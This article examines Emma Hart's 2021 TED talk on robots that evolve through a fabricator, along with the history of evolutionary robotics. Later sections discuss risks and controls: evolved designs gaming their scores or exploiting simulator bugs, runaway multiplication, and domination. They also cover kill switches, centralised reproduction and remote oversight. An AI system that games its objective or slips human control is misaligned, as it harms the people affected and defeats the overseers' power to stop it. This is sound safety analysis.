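# Emma Hart's TED talk on robots that design and reproduce themselves

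## Artificial evolution and robots before the talk

In December 2021 the computer scientist Emma Hart gave a ten-minute talk at the TEDWomen conference in Palm Springs about robots that design and reproduce themselves. Engineers cannot plan well for poorly understood places, such as asteroids, ocean trenches or the inside of a nuclear reactor. Hart proposed using a computerised form of evolution to breed robots on site. By then researchers had been breeding objects, and later robots, for nearly sixty years, and her project grew out of that work.

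Hart has held a chair at Edinburgh Napier University since 2008 and leads a group there that develops algorithms inspired by biological evolution. In 2020 she joined the steering committee that developed Scotland's AI strategy, published in 2021, according to her university staff page, *Emma Hart*.

### How artificial evolution works

Artificial evolution improves designs without anyone having to work out in advance what a good one looks like or know why it works. A program starts with a batch of designs, often random ones, and scores each on some task. It picks parents, favouring the high scorers, and makes offspring by copying a parent with small random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (crossover). It then scores the offspring and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations.

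Evolutionary robotics uses this procedure to design a robot's control software, its body, or both. The program copies and mutates a blueprint, which is a digital description of the robot's body and "brain" (the control software). Technical papers call this blueprint the genotype or genome, and Hart calls it digital DNA. The fitness score measures how well a robot did its task, which determines how likely it is to have offspring.

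Suppose a blueprint has two numbers, a robot's leg length and the speed at which its legs swing, and the score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. Three robots cover 10, 30 and 60 cm. Under one common rule, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, so each time the program picks a parent, the third robot has a 60% chance and the first has 10%. A child of the third robot might inherit its leg length but swing its legs a little faster. If the child covers more distance as a result, faster swinging tends to spread over later generations.

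If the simulator's floor had more grip than a real one, the robot that travelled 60 cm in simulation might skid and travel only 15 cm once built. This difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world is called the reality gap. It is worse than ordinary modelling error because a search that rewards high scores also rewards designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (2017) note this tendency in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*.

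The obvious solution is to build and test every candidate, but this is slow. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) pointed out that most artificial evolution had taken place inside computers, though people sometimes built the winning design afterwards. They wanted the evolving objects to be physical from birth to removal. Guszti Eiben later became one of Hart's collaborators.

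### From a folding plate to a satellite antenna

*Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robotic Ecosystems* (Hart, 2019) begins its account with an experiment in a wind tunnel, whose designers ran the search by hand, so the history does not run neatly from digital to physical.

Three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, put a plate with folding joints into an air stream and looked for the shape with the least drag. They expected the answer to be a flat plate, which made this a good test of a search method. Adjusting one joint at a time and following the steepest local improvement both got stuck at an S-shaped fold. Rechenberg proposed making small random changes and keeping the new shape only if the drag fell, and this worked.

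Schwefel described the details in an interview, Genetic Argonaut's *Forty Five Years Of Evolution Strategies* (2009). The students drew their mutations with children's playing chips that had a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. With two chips, a double plus (probability 1/4) moved a variable up, a double minus (1/4) moved it down, and a mixed throw (1/2) left it alone. Each generation had one parent and one offspring, because there was no population of objects to work with. So the thing that evolved was a shape, and the only thing anyone built was a plate to fold and refold. (Hart dates the experiment to 1965. The interview marks the anniversary of 12 June 1964.)

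Schwefel soon showed in his diploma thesis that a search with such small steps can itself get stuck too early. Later in the decade, working in industry, he evolved a nozzle for hot water that flashes into steam as it passes through. In 2009 he still thought that nobody could simulate that flow well enough to design the nozzle by computer, which would leave testing real nozzles as the only option.

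Radio antennas are a much easier case for simulation, and NASA took the digital route with them. On 22 March 2006 its Space Technology 5 mission put three satellites into orbit, each about half a metre across, with an evolved antenna aboard. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they made it. The blueprint was a list of construction steps arranged as a tree: add a piece of wire of this length and thickness, or turn by this angle about one of three axes. A program followed the steps, simulated the resulting antenna and multiplied three penalties together:

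F = (impedance mismatch) × (error in gain) × (number of angles with too little gain)

Gain here is the strength of the signal in a given direction. The program searched for the lowest F, so a lower score was better.

Engineers settled much of the design before the search began. They chose a wire antenna with four identical arms, so that only one arm had to evolve. Then the mission moved to a lower orbit, where the satellites needed some signal straight overhead, which a four-armed design can't provide. The engineers switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because they had found them hard to fabricate precisely, and rewrote part of the score. They had a new antenna in under a month. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two of the contractor's conventional ones. The evolved design also took about three person-months, against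 five for the conventional one.

This was the first computer-evolved hardware in space and a success for the method, but the method is harder to apply to robots. An antenna has no moving parts and touches nothing, and the physics that determines its score is well understood. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues note in *The ARE Robot Fabricator* that evolving in simulation and building afterwards works for antennas, but that a mobile robot's interactions with its surroundings are hard to simulate accurately.

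### Robots evolved in simulation, then built

Results from six years before the antenna flew already showed the contrast. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved whole robots, body and brain together, with a program called GOLEM at Brandeis University in Massachusetts. The available parts were bars, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons that drove the motors. The robots had no sensors. Each run began with 200 blueprints containing no bars or neurons, and mutation added, altered and removed parts. A robot's score was the net distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network.

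Typically no machine moved for the first several tens of generations, because movement requires at least a varying neural signal and a motor connected to it. The runs lasted 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations, and ended with crawling machines of around 20 parts.

Lipson and Pollack then built three of the winners. A 3D printer made each body in one piece, joints included, in 12 to 22 hours, and people snapped in the motors. The built machines moved in the same manner as their simulated originals. They did not all move as far:

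| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built (cm, adjusted for scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

The limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped on the real surface because the simulator had friction wrong. For evolution, the machines' ranking matters more than the distances they travelled. The tetrahedron came last of the three in simulation but first on a real floor, so a program that bred from the simulated scores would have favoured the wrong parents. Three machines are a very small sample, but GOLEM could not detect or correct such mistakes because evolution was over before printing began. Lipson and Pollack recognised this and wrote that the process would eventually have to accept feedback from the machines it produced.

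### Robots tested in hardware

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida scored every robot in the real world, without simulated tests. Their "mother robot", a project of ETH Zurich and the University of Cambridge, was an industrial arm with a gripper and a supply of hot glue. It assembled small crawlers from 6 cm motorised cubes and 3 cm wooden cubes.

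A blueprint had one to five genes, one for each cube. Each gene was a building step in which the arm turned the half-finished robot, picked up a cube, turned the cube and glued it on top. The genes for motorised cubes also set how far the motor swung and when. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. The blueprints of the fastest robots passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutation and crossover produced the rest.

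The five experiments each ran for ten generations of ten robots, making 500 robots in all. Speeds rose in every experiment. In the best case, the average speed of the three fastest robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 cm per second, and in the weakest, from 5.0 to 7.2. The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* says speed more than doubled, but this was true of only two experiments (in a third it exactly doubled). It also overstates the mother robot's independence by saying it worked "without any human intervention". People took every robot apart after its test and cleaned off the glue. In the fifth experiment, they also steadied robots that would have toppled during assembly and disabled motors that looked likely to hit a neighbouring cube.

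In the first four experiments, the arm could only build robots that stood unaided at every stage, and after several generations a single shape dominated each population. In the fifth, a person held the unstable robots, the range of shapes was the widest, and new successful shapes were still appearing in the last generation. Brodbeck and colleagues attribute this to the relaxed building constraint. They may well be right, but the fifth experiment also started from blueprints that had done well before and used more drastic mutations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. A blueprint that the arm cannot build never gets a score, whatever its merits, and Hart's project would face the same limit.

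Time is another constraint. Each robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test, according to the university. At that rate, GOLEM's 100,000 evaluations would have taken almost two years of nonstop work.

The mother robot's offspring had no sensors, and a desktop computer chose which of them would reproduce. Eiben's group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam wanted robots that share a space, find each other and breed. In 2016 it demonstrated one round of this in a project called Robot Baby. The two parents, the "spider" and the "gecko", were made of 3D-printed blocks and ready-made parts such as motors and batteries. Jelisavcic and colleagues report that printing each robot and assembling it by hand took about a day. The robots then took 20 to 30 minutes to learn to walk, and one that got close enough to a red light counted as an adult. The two adults sent their blueprints over a wireless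 network to a server, which mixed and mutated them, and people printed and assembled the child.

This was a very weak test of evolution, because two robots allowed no choice of mate, and therefore no selection, and produced only one child rather than a population. Jelisavcic and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they had set out to show a single reproduction cycle. The project added a learning stage that the earlier experiments lacked. A child's body came from its parents' blueprints, but its controller started from random settings, so every newborn robot had to learn to use a body that might resemble neither parent's. The group estimated that with more printers, and with parts printed ahead of time, it could make about 100 robots in a month.

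### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wrote in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018) that he and his colleagues had been trying to win funding for some five years. The colleagues were Hart at Edinburgh Napier, Andy Tyrrell and Jon Timmis at the University of York, and Eiben in Amsterdam. Their project, Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), held its first meeting in York in the summer of 2018. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for four years of work. VU Magazine (2018) put the grant at over 2 million euros. Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* lists the university's share as £366,412 and the project's dates as August 2018 to December 2022.

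The University of York's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* describes the team's goal as a facility where robots could reproduce and a colony could evolve in real time while performing tasks that people set. In the longer run, the team hoped for populations of robots that live and work in difficult places without direct human oversight.

GOLEM was fast but unreliable, while the mother robot was reliable but slow. ARE's plan was to run simulated and physical evolution side by side, using the same kind of blueprint in both so that a simulated robot and a physical one could have a child together. Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass while one physical robot was being tested, so they planned to give the physical results more weight. Whether this closes the reality gap depends on how often physical results can override simulated ones, which depends on how quickly the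 project can build robots.

The first intended use was clearing up old nuclear power plants. Hart (2020) explained this choice by pointing out that an engineer who does not know what the inside of a reactor is like cannot say what size a robot should be or whether it needs wheels, legs or grippers. She argued that because natural evolution has produced life forms for practically every niche on Earth, artificial evolution might plausibly produce specialised robots for places like this. Hale and colleagues call the same idea a reasonable hypothesis, which seems about as strong as the claim should be, given that nature has had far more time and many more bodies to work with. TechSPARK reported that the project planned to test its robots in a mock nuclear plant. That is a sensible place to start, but the people who build a mock-up must already have some idea of what a reactor looks like inside,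 so success there would be weaker evidence of how the robots would perform in truly unknown places.

The work depended on the robot fabricator, a 3D printer and a robot arm that build a robot from its blueprint. In the 2019 demonstration by Hale and colleagues, a person still carried the printed skeleton to the arm and fitted the wheels. In September 2020, Hart wrote that the teams in York and Bristol had built what they needed to print and assemble robots without human intervention, and that, Covid-19 permitting, they were starting to test the first generation.

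## The talk of December 2021: its argument and its machinery

Hart's TEDWomen talk went online in April 2022, according to the speaker's note for her later lecture *Machines designing Machines*. The talk appears under two titles, *Self-assembling robots and the potential of artificial evolution* and *The radical potential of self-evolving robots*. Two months before giving it, she made much the same case to researchers in a University of York seminar, *Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robotics Ecosystems* (2021).

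### Why build the robots on arrival

Hart's argument starts from the premise that engineers can't design well for places they know little about. She had earlier illustrated this with nuclear reactors, and her colleague Eiben uses the example of a remote rainforest. In *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021), he asks whether a robot there should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it. Either body would then need control software to match. He grants that conventional engineering works well where conditions are fairly simple and known in advance.

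Hart next argues that if a robot travels for years and arrives without the right tool, the mission has wasted those years. She would send a system that designs and builds robots after it arrives, so that a bad design would ruin only one robot, not the whole mission.

Such a system needs a design method that doesn't depend on understanding the place first. Hart proposes artificial evolution, claiming that it finds designs engineers would not and that engineers can reproduce its three ingredients in a machine. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, list these ingredients as replication, variation and selection, and hold that evolution can happen in any medium where all three are present.

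The claim about ingredients is the safest part of the argument, since the mother robot had already used all three on simple hardware. But the claim does not predict how good the resulting robots will be or how long they will take to appear. Eiben notes that nature needed billions of years to produce sophisticated life, and he leaves open whether robots would need weeks, years or millennia. Hart was also careful in her York abstract, where she called the approach "a potential solution" and said that the need to manufacture robots autonomously would force some rethinking of standard methods.

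### One robot, from blueprint to parent

In the version of the cycle that Hale and colleagues demonstrated in 2019, a robot's blueprint gave the position and orientation of each organ, the project's word for a ready-made part such as a wheel or a sensor. A program added a plastic skeleton to join the organs, then checked whether the robot fabricator could make the result. Each piece had to fit in the printer, no organs could overlap, the arm had to be able to reach every attachment point, and there had to be enough organs in stock. A robot that failed any check scored zero and was not built.

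The team also ran evolution with the checks switched off, and the resulting robots showed why the checks were necessary. One had overlapping organs and scored well because of a bug in the simulator. Another used more organs than the fabricator had, and a third was too big to print. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) later gave the name "viable phenotype space" to the robots that a blueprint can describe and engineers can build and reliably test.

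If the blueprint passes, a 3D printer makes the skeleton. The printer can't make motors, sensors or electronics, so a robot arm adds those from a store of organs. *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution* (Hale, Angus and colleagues, 2020) describes the process the team was working towards. The arm twists a "head", containing a small computer, a battery and a camera, into the new skeleton and uses it as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer. Electromagnets then grip the head while the arm clips on the other organs and plugs in their cables. The engineers had to switch to coiled cables because straight ones tangled and blocked later connections. They also chose to assemble limbs from the tip inwards, because every clip adds a little wobble, and on a long limb built outwards the errors would add up until the arm could no longer attach anything at the far end.

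A central fabricator makes every child robot, and the parents contribute only their blueprints. The robots do not build themselves or one another, although they are called "self-assembling" in one of the talk's titles. Hale and colleagues rejected self-replicating robots for reasons of ethics and safety.

The new robot then goes to what Hart calls a kindergarten, where its body stays the same while a program searches for better control settings. If one parent drives on two wheels and the other drags itself along with a jointed leg, their child might get one wheel and the leg, with control software that has outputs for two wheels and none for a leg. Eiben argues that such a mismatch can arise however capable the parents were, so robots whose bodies evolve also need to learn. The kindergarten stage ends with an exam. Robots that pass become fertile adults, and those that fail leave the population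 without breeding.

Adult robots move to an arena, where they perform tasks set by people and may become parents. A program or a human "breeder" can choose the pairs, and each child's blueprint is then checked before the robot is built.

One of those parents may exist only in simulation. A program called the Ecosystem Manager passes blueprints between the simulated and physical populations, and the child of a mixed pair can be born in either world or in both, according to Edinburgh Napier University's project summary. A child born in both would be especially useful because the team could compare the two versions and correct the simulator.

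Much of this cycle was still a plan when Hart spoke. She had reported in 2020 that the fabricator worked and that programs could generate varied bodies in simulation, but Hale, Angus and colleagues said their example bodies had not yet evolved for any task. The remaining step was to score physical robots and breed from them, generation after generation. Eiben wrote in July 2021 that a complete system of this kind had "never been realized". Sending one to another planet was a prediction about a later technology. The talk's published description says only that the work "could" make artificial evolution possible.

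### Four hours a robot

Printing sets the pace of physical evolution. Hart's figures are about four hours for a physical robot and seconds for a simulated one. The first held up well: Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured an average printing time of four hours and three minutes. Take a population of ten, the size the mother robot used, and a single printer:

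10 robots × 4 hours = 40 hours per generation

100 generations × 40 hours = 4,000 hours ≈ 167 days

Making a thousand robots would take five and a half months of printing day and night, even with no failures and no time set aside for learning or testing. If simulating one robot takes ten seconds, a computer can simulate the same thousand in under three hours.

Hale and colleagues proposed using one arm to serve several printers, since assembly is much quicker than printing. Ten printers would cut the printing time to about 17 days. With a population of ten, more printers wouldn't shorten this further, because the next generation's blueprints don't exist until the current generation has been scored. Learning could then take longer than printing. If each robot needs half an hour in the kindergarten, roughly what the Robot Baby parents took to learn to walk, and only one can use it at a time,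 a thousand robots need 21 days there.

None of this rules out the idea. Half a year is a tolerable wait on a mission that has already travelled for several years, and the mother robot's crawlers got faster within ten generations, which would take 17 days even on one printer. Digital Trends quoted a member of the ARE team as expecting that, with tests in the real planetary environment, "very quickly, you figure out which ones are going to be successful". Tests may quickly separate good robots from bad ones, but producing good ones could take far more than a thousand attempts. At four hours a robot, a single printer would need about 46 years to match GOLEM's 100,000 evaluations.

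So most of the searching has to happen in simulation. During one four-hour print, a simulator that takes ten seconds per robot can test 1,440 robots, or 144 generations of ten. But a simulator needs a model of the environment, and Hart's argument began from the premise that nobody has a good one. (This objection is inferred from the figures, not taken from a published critic.) ARE would presumably answer that physical tests correct the simulator as they go along. In that case, the system would rely most on simulation soon after landing, when the simulation was least accurate.

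### Designs that engineers would not think of

In a Guardian article, Hart illustrated evolution's creativity with a damaged six-legged robot and a circuit that exploited flaws in its chip. Both examples come from real experiments and are more complicated than they sound.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) describe the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They wanted it to keep walking after an injury. Before any injury, they used artificial evolution in simulation to look for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. Five levels of contact for each of six feet make 15,625 combinations, and the search found gaits for about 13,000. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground all the time. Lehman and colleagues recount that the team thought this was impossible until they saw a video of the simulated robot lying on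 its back and walking on its elbows. The simulated robot was undamaged, and its feet were in the air because the search was looking for a gait that met this requirement.

The experiments on actual damage are more relevant to Hart's case. Cully and colleagues shortened, disconnected or removed legs on the physical robot, which then tried gaits from its stored collection. It typically needed about a minute and eight trials to find a good one. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 using a standard hand-designed gait. The evolved gaits were also about 30% faster than that standard gait on the undamaged robot, which is decent evidence that evolution can beat a human design.

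The same result suggests an objection to breeding new bodies, though Cully and colleagues were not writing about Hart's proposal. Their robot adapted to an unexpected problem in under two minutes using the body it already had, whereas the fabricator would need four hours to print a replacement. Relearning therefore seems the better first response to a broken leg or an awkward surface. A new body makes sense when the robot needs an ability that no change of gait can provide, such as picking things up.

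Adrian Thompson produced the circuit by evolving the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Thompson then disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute the drop to a subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would not have considered.

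A search that uses whatever is there, including things no engineer would think to look for, is attractive on an asteroid. It also favours testing robots on the spot, where they can adapt to the conditions they will work in. But Thompson's circuit was so closely fitted to its conditions that a change of temperature could break it. ARE's robots might have a similar weakness, since the fabricator reuses its organs. A design that relied on one motor's quirks could fail when the arm builds it again with another motor. This is a guess by analogy, not something the project had observed.

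The evidence also has a selection effect, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The collection shows that surprises happen, but it doesn't show how often evolution beats a competent engineer. The story most relevant to Hart may be a modest one about physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected the robots to evolve a well-known way of steering towards a light, but many of them spun towards it instead. Spinning looked inefficient, but it coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

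### What people still have to choose and supply

Someone has to decide what counts as success, which is harder than it sounds. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, scored them on average speed over ten seconds, hoping for walkers. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over. Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumpers and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some were towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced long, top-heavy poles that somersaulted, swinging the foot into the air without jumping.

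Physical testing would not remove this problem, because a tall robot can fall over on a real floor too. Sims and Krcah could see what had gone wrong in their results and change the rules, but a fabricator on another planet might spend weeks printing tall robots before anyone on Earth noticed.

Eiben separates two kinds of selection. The environment weeds out robots that can't function in it, with no extra work from people, but people must still program the robots to prefer mates that do useful work. Hart's premise about ignorance therefore has to be fairly narrow. The designers don't know which body will suit the place, but they do know what they want done there and how to measure it. That seems reasonable for collecting rock samples, but less obviously so for open-ended exploration, where part of the point is to find out what is worth doing.

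Eiben says that a fabricator on another planet would need either a stock of ready-made components or a more advanced printer fed with local materials. ARE had a stock of ready-made components. Hale, Angus and colleagues say that even a modest physical population would need dozens of organs, although the arm could reuse them in each new generation.

This brings back the problem of the missing tool. If the mission needs a drill and nobody packed a drill organ, breeding cannot produce one. This is an inference from the design, not a criticism that the project's members make. The printer reduces the problem because it can make passive shapes, and Hale and colleagues suggest that evolution could eventually design wheels or gripper fingers too. Parts that combine in thousands of ways are still more likely to suit the mission than one finished robot. But the engineers have to foresee which parts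 will be useful, so Hart's proposal reduces the need for foresight without eliminating it.

The design of the parts matters as well as which parts are chosen. In one simulated search that should have used every type of organ equally, Hale, Angus and colleagues noticed too few wheels. The angle of a clip often made the wheel collide with the skeleton, so the program discarded it. When they moved the clip, wheels became more common. Someone looking only at the evolved robots might have concluded that wheels were a bad idea.

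Hart closed the talk with a case for greener robots, and the project's hardware gives it some support. The arm can recover the organs from old robots, and the skeletons are made of PLA, a plant-based plastic that is recyclable and biodegradable. However, Hale and colleagues list the waste from one-off skeletons as a possible ethical issue, and in 2019 they said only that it "may" be possible to melt them down for new ones. A hundred generations of ten robots would leave a thousand used skeletons. On an asteroid, nothing living could break the plastic down, so the environmental case would depend almost entirely on being able to melt the skeletons for reuse.

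## What Hart said about danger and oversight, 2021 to 2022

Hart named no danger in her TEDWomen talk and proposed no safeguard. She said the system could run "completely autonomously" or that a human breeder could guide it, but she presented the breeder as a way to get useful traits, not as someone who might have to stop the system. Her warnings appeared in newspaper and magazine articles, some of them published before the talk. In the Guardian, six months before the talk, she had asked for a shutdown button.

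A breeder adds some safety, whatever the original purpose, because the person who picks the parents can refuse to breed from a robot that behaves badly. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to whether people help with selection and whether they help with reproduction. When people help with both, they use evolution to design one good robot. Evolution runs in a mock-up until the robot is good enough, and a factory then makes copies. When people help with neither, the population can go on adapting indefinitely. In both of Hart's options, machines build the robots, and the options differ only in who selects the parents.

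### People as a bottleneck

In February 2021 Hart described the project in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. She imagined robots that could help build homes for people on other planets, "far away from human oversight". She wrote that evolving physical robots still took a great deal of human oversight, and that to design a useful robot for a distant planet, "we'll need to remove the human from the loop". She mentioned no risk from the robots themselves.

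Oversight here mostly means labour, such as the cleaning and steadying that the mother robot's crawlers needed, which nobody can do from another planet. People could still have the authority to halt the process or veto a robot even if the fabricator needed no helpers, so Hart's goal in February doesn't contradict the safeguards she proposed later. But she didn't distinguish labour from authority in the article, and a reader could easily think she wanted to remove both kinds of oversight.

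Four months later, in the Guardian, she did discuss control. She asked for rules like those on genetically modified crops, a button to shut the system down, and limits on the raw materials available for new robots.

Crops and evolving robots might both spread after release, so both have to be checked first. The comparison is less useful for deciding what to check, because regulators usually assess a particular modified plant and expect its descendants to resemble it, whereas an evolving robot population is only useful if the descendants differ.

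Existing rules for robots don't fill the gap. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of human-shaped robots that keep changing after deployment, safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour is fixed before it enters use. They offer no clear way to recertify a machine that changes, and there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. The survey suggests requiring approval for each update. For ARE, the natural equivalent would be to approve each new robot.

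### Designing a process instead of a product

A month before the talk, Hart's ARE colleague Eiben published a much fuller account of the risks with an ecologist and two philosophers. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea of "second-order engineering", in which engineers design an evolutionary system that then designs the robot. This gives them less influence over the result than they would normally have by designing the robot themselves.

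Evolution makes this worse in two ways. It produces many failures for each success, and when it works in hardware, each failure is a real machine that might do harm. It can also make large jumps by putting an existing feature to a new use, so earlier generations may be a poor guide to the next one. Eiben and colleagues think even animal-level intelligence could be enough for significant harm, especially if many robots cooperated as ants and wasps do.

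They describe three risks. Multiplication is the risk that robots become so numerous that they use up space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips a field although a single locust is harmless. Maladaptation is the risk that robots get better at their task in ways that hurt people, such as by dismantling houses for stones or cutting up car tyres for rubber. Domination is the risk that robots become superior to people and start arranging human life, perhaps benevolently, as a parent restricts a child.

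These dangers are not equally plausible for the machines ARE was building. A robot with a plastic skeleton, wheels and a small computer is very unlikely to dominate people. How fast robots could multiply depends on how they reproduce. If every robot could make one copy of itself in four hours, a single robot would become more than a million in 80 hours. A fabricator with one printer, also taking four hours per robot, would make 20 in that time.

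Maladaptation can happen with existing technology. Karl Sims's falling towers were a harmless case, earning a high score without doing what he wanted. The risk is also hard to separate from the main attraction of Hart's proposal, which is that evolution could find designs engineers would never think of. Engineers can't write rules in advance against all the ways such designs might misbehave.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) treats this as a problem of safe exploration, in which evolution must try new solutions while never, or hardly ever, doing something catastrophic. It tentatively concludes that this may be impossible without some human oversight. Experimenters currently build safeguards for one robot or one type of task at a time. Because human attention is limited, the practical aim is to get the most safety from a small amount of it. This is more modest than removing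 human oversight altogether, and probably more realistic.

Eiben and colleagues propose three kinds of control. The most concrete is centralised reproduction, in which only a supervised facility can make new robots. Its staff could count the robots, cap the number made each day, test new ones before release and, if necessary, shut the facility down. They could also check each blueprint before building the robot and delete any that failed a safety test, which is much easier than catching a robot after its release.

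Another control is to predict where evolution is heading, using records of robots' actions, sensor readings, messages and internal processes. People can record these in far more detail for a robot than for an animal. Eiben and colleagues admit that such forecasts are beyond current methods and may have fundamental limits, but they point out that weather and epidemic models are useful without being exact. The comparison seems a little generous, because weather forecasters have decades of records of the same atmosphere, while robot evolution is meant to produce new robots with no track record.

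The third control is "value loading", a term Eiben and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means giving robots goals that keep them safe, such as not reproducing outside the facility. Since evolution changes what robots inherit, someone would have to check that each newborn still had those goals. They also warn that an evolving population may outgrow any fixed set of safeguards, so people would have to keep revising them.

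They also ask who would be responsible for harm. They borrow a test that requires the system's behaviour to follow human interests and to be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. Centralised reproduction and prediction do much to meet the first requirement. The second can't yet be met, they say, because nobody understands well enough how such evolution unfolds. It isn't clear that the people who wrote the mutation rules can answer for what emerges several generations later. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) lists the same question as unresolved. The candidates it gives are the manufacturer, the operator and the evolutionary mechanism itself, though an injured person would have nobody to sue if the mechanism were held responsible.

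Robots that reproduce and evolve might also strike people as a form of life, and some would then see using the kill switch as killing. Eiben and colleagues note that this could make people less willing to use the controls, but they don't settle whether the view would be right.

### An overseer with a kill switch

Hart gave her most direct warning in New Scientist in February 2022, two months after the talk. ZME Science quotes her as writing that "we also run the risk that things might get out of control", with unintended behaviours that could cause damage or even harm people. She wanted people to think about these risks while the technology was still being developed.

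Her proposals overlap heavily with those of Eiben and colleagues. She suggested monitoring the evolved robots continually and using the data to build models that predict problems. She repeated the idea of limiting materials. But she wrote that the "most obvious and effective solution" was centralised reproduction under a human overseer with a kill switch.

The idea of a switch to stop evolution was about ten years old by then. In their 2012 paper on embodied evolution, Eiben and colleagues called it highly irresponsible to risk uncontrolled population growth. They considered keeping all experiments in sealed facilities, like those for dangerous germs, but this would rule out any use in which robots have to move about freely, so they proposed the switch instead. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben explain that a central "birth clinic" makes such a switch easy to install,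 because closing the clinic stops evolution. They describe the clinic as a single point of failure from the robots' point of view. It is also one for the mission, since a jammed assembly arm would end the breeding too.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben call free evolution and the power to stop it "apparently contradictory" objectives. In the scheme they describe, the switch stops new robots from being produced but leaves existing ones running, so a robot that is already misbehaving would have to be turned off some other way.

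In a 2026 dispute about AI software that can evolve, biologists and philosophers debated how much safety comes from controlling breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls evolution domestication when people set the goals and control reproduction, and contrasts it with selection that nobody directs. Hart's overseer would make ARE a case of domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, breeders have to judge them by their behaviour in tests, which can miss rare catastrophic failures.

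This applies to robots too. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in every thousand runs. It would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 test runs without an incident. If each run lasts half an hour, those tests would take just over two days, compared with four hours to print the robot. An overseer who tested for such faults would slow an already slow process and still miss most of them. Centralised reproduction would still help, because it would stop a dangerous design from spreading once someone had noticed it.

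The overseer also needs to know when to act. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between controlled breeding and open-ended evolution will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They are writing about software, but the same problem applies to using a kill switch on a robot fabricator. The overseer would have an obvious reason to stop the fabricator if a robot tried to grip a person, but not if the robots got slightly faster and rougher over ten generations.

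### Oversight at a distance

Hart's case for evolving robots is strongest for places that people can't reach, where an overseer can also do the least. Nitschke and Eiben recommend the central clinic as a safeguard, but they also imagine robot factories that someone could drop into any remote and hostile environment, where they might run until they lost power.

A nuclear reactor on Earth is a much easier case. ARE planned to do all its breeding in its own facility and then send an evolved robot into the mock-up plant. Eiben told Communications of the ACM that the robot would take a temperature reading there and bring back a sample of junk. Only the evolved robot has to work without people beside it. During the evolution, people can stand next to the fabricator, inspect every new robot and stop the process by cutting the power.

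Oversight is harder on other planets, though perhaps not as hard for reproduction as it seems. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars. If one print takes four hours, an overseer on Earth has time to review each blueprint and approve or reject it. The fabricator could be set to print only with permission, so that a lost connection would stop reproduction instead of leaving it unsupervised, but then a broken antenna could end the mission.

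The delay matters more for behaviour, since a robot can wreck equipment long before anyone on Earth knows about it. On an asteroid there is nobody to hurt, but robots could hurt people in the scenario from Hart's Conversation article, where they prepare a planet for humans who then move in among them. An ocean trench may be worse than either, because radio barely penetrates seawater and there is wildlife to harm.

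Winfield, the ARE roboticist in Bristol, had a different answer, which doesn't depend on a supervisor. In April 2021 he told Digital Trends, in *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here*, that the system "cannot run away" on another planet because it would arrive with a limited supply of motors, sensors and electronics. Those parts would gradually fail, and so would the fabricators. He also preferred central hardware because it is easy to stop. He wanted to avoid accidentally creating von Neumann replicators, machines that make copies of themselves that can also self-copy, which he called "a very bad idea".

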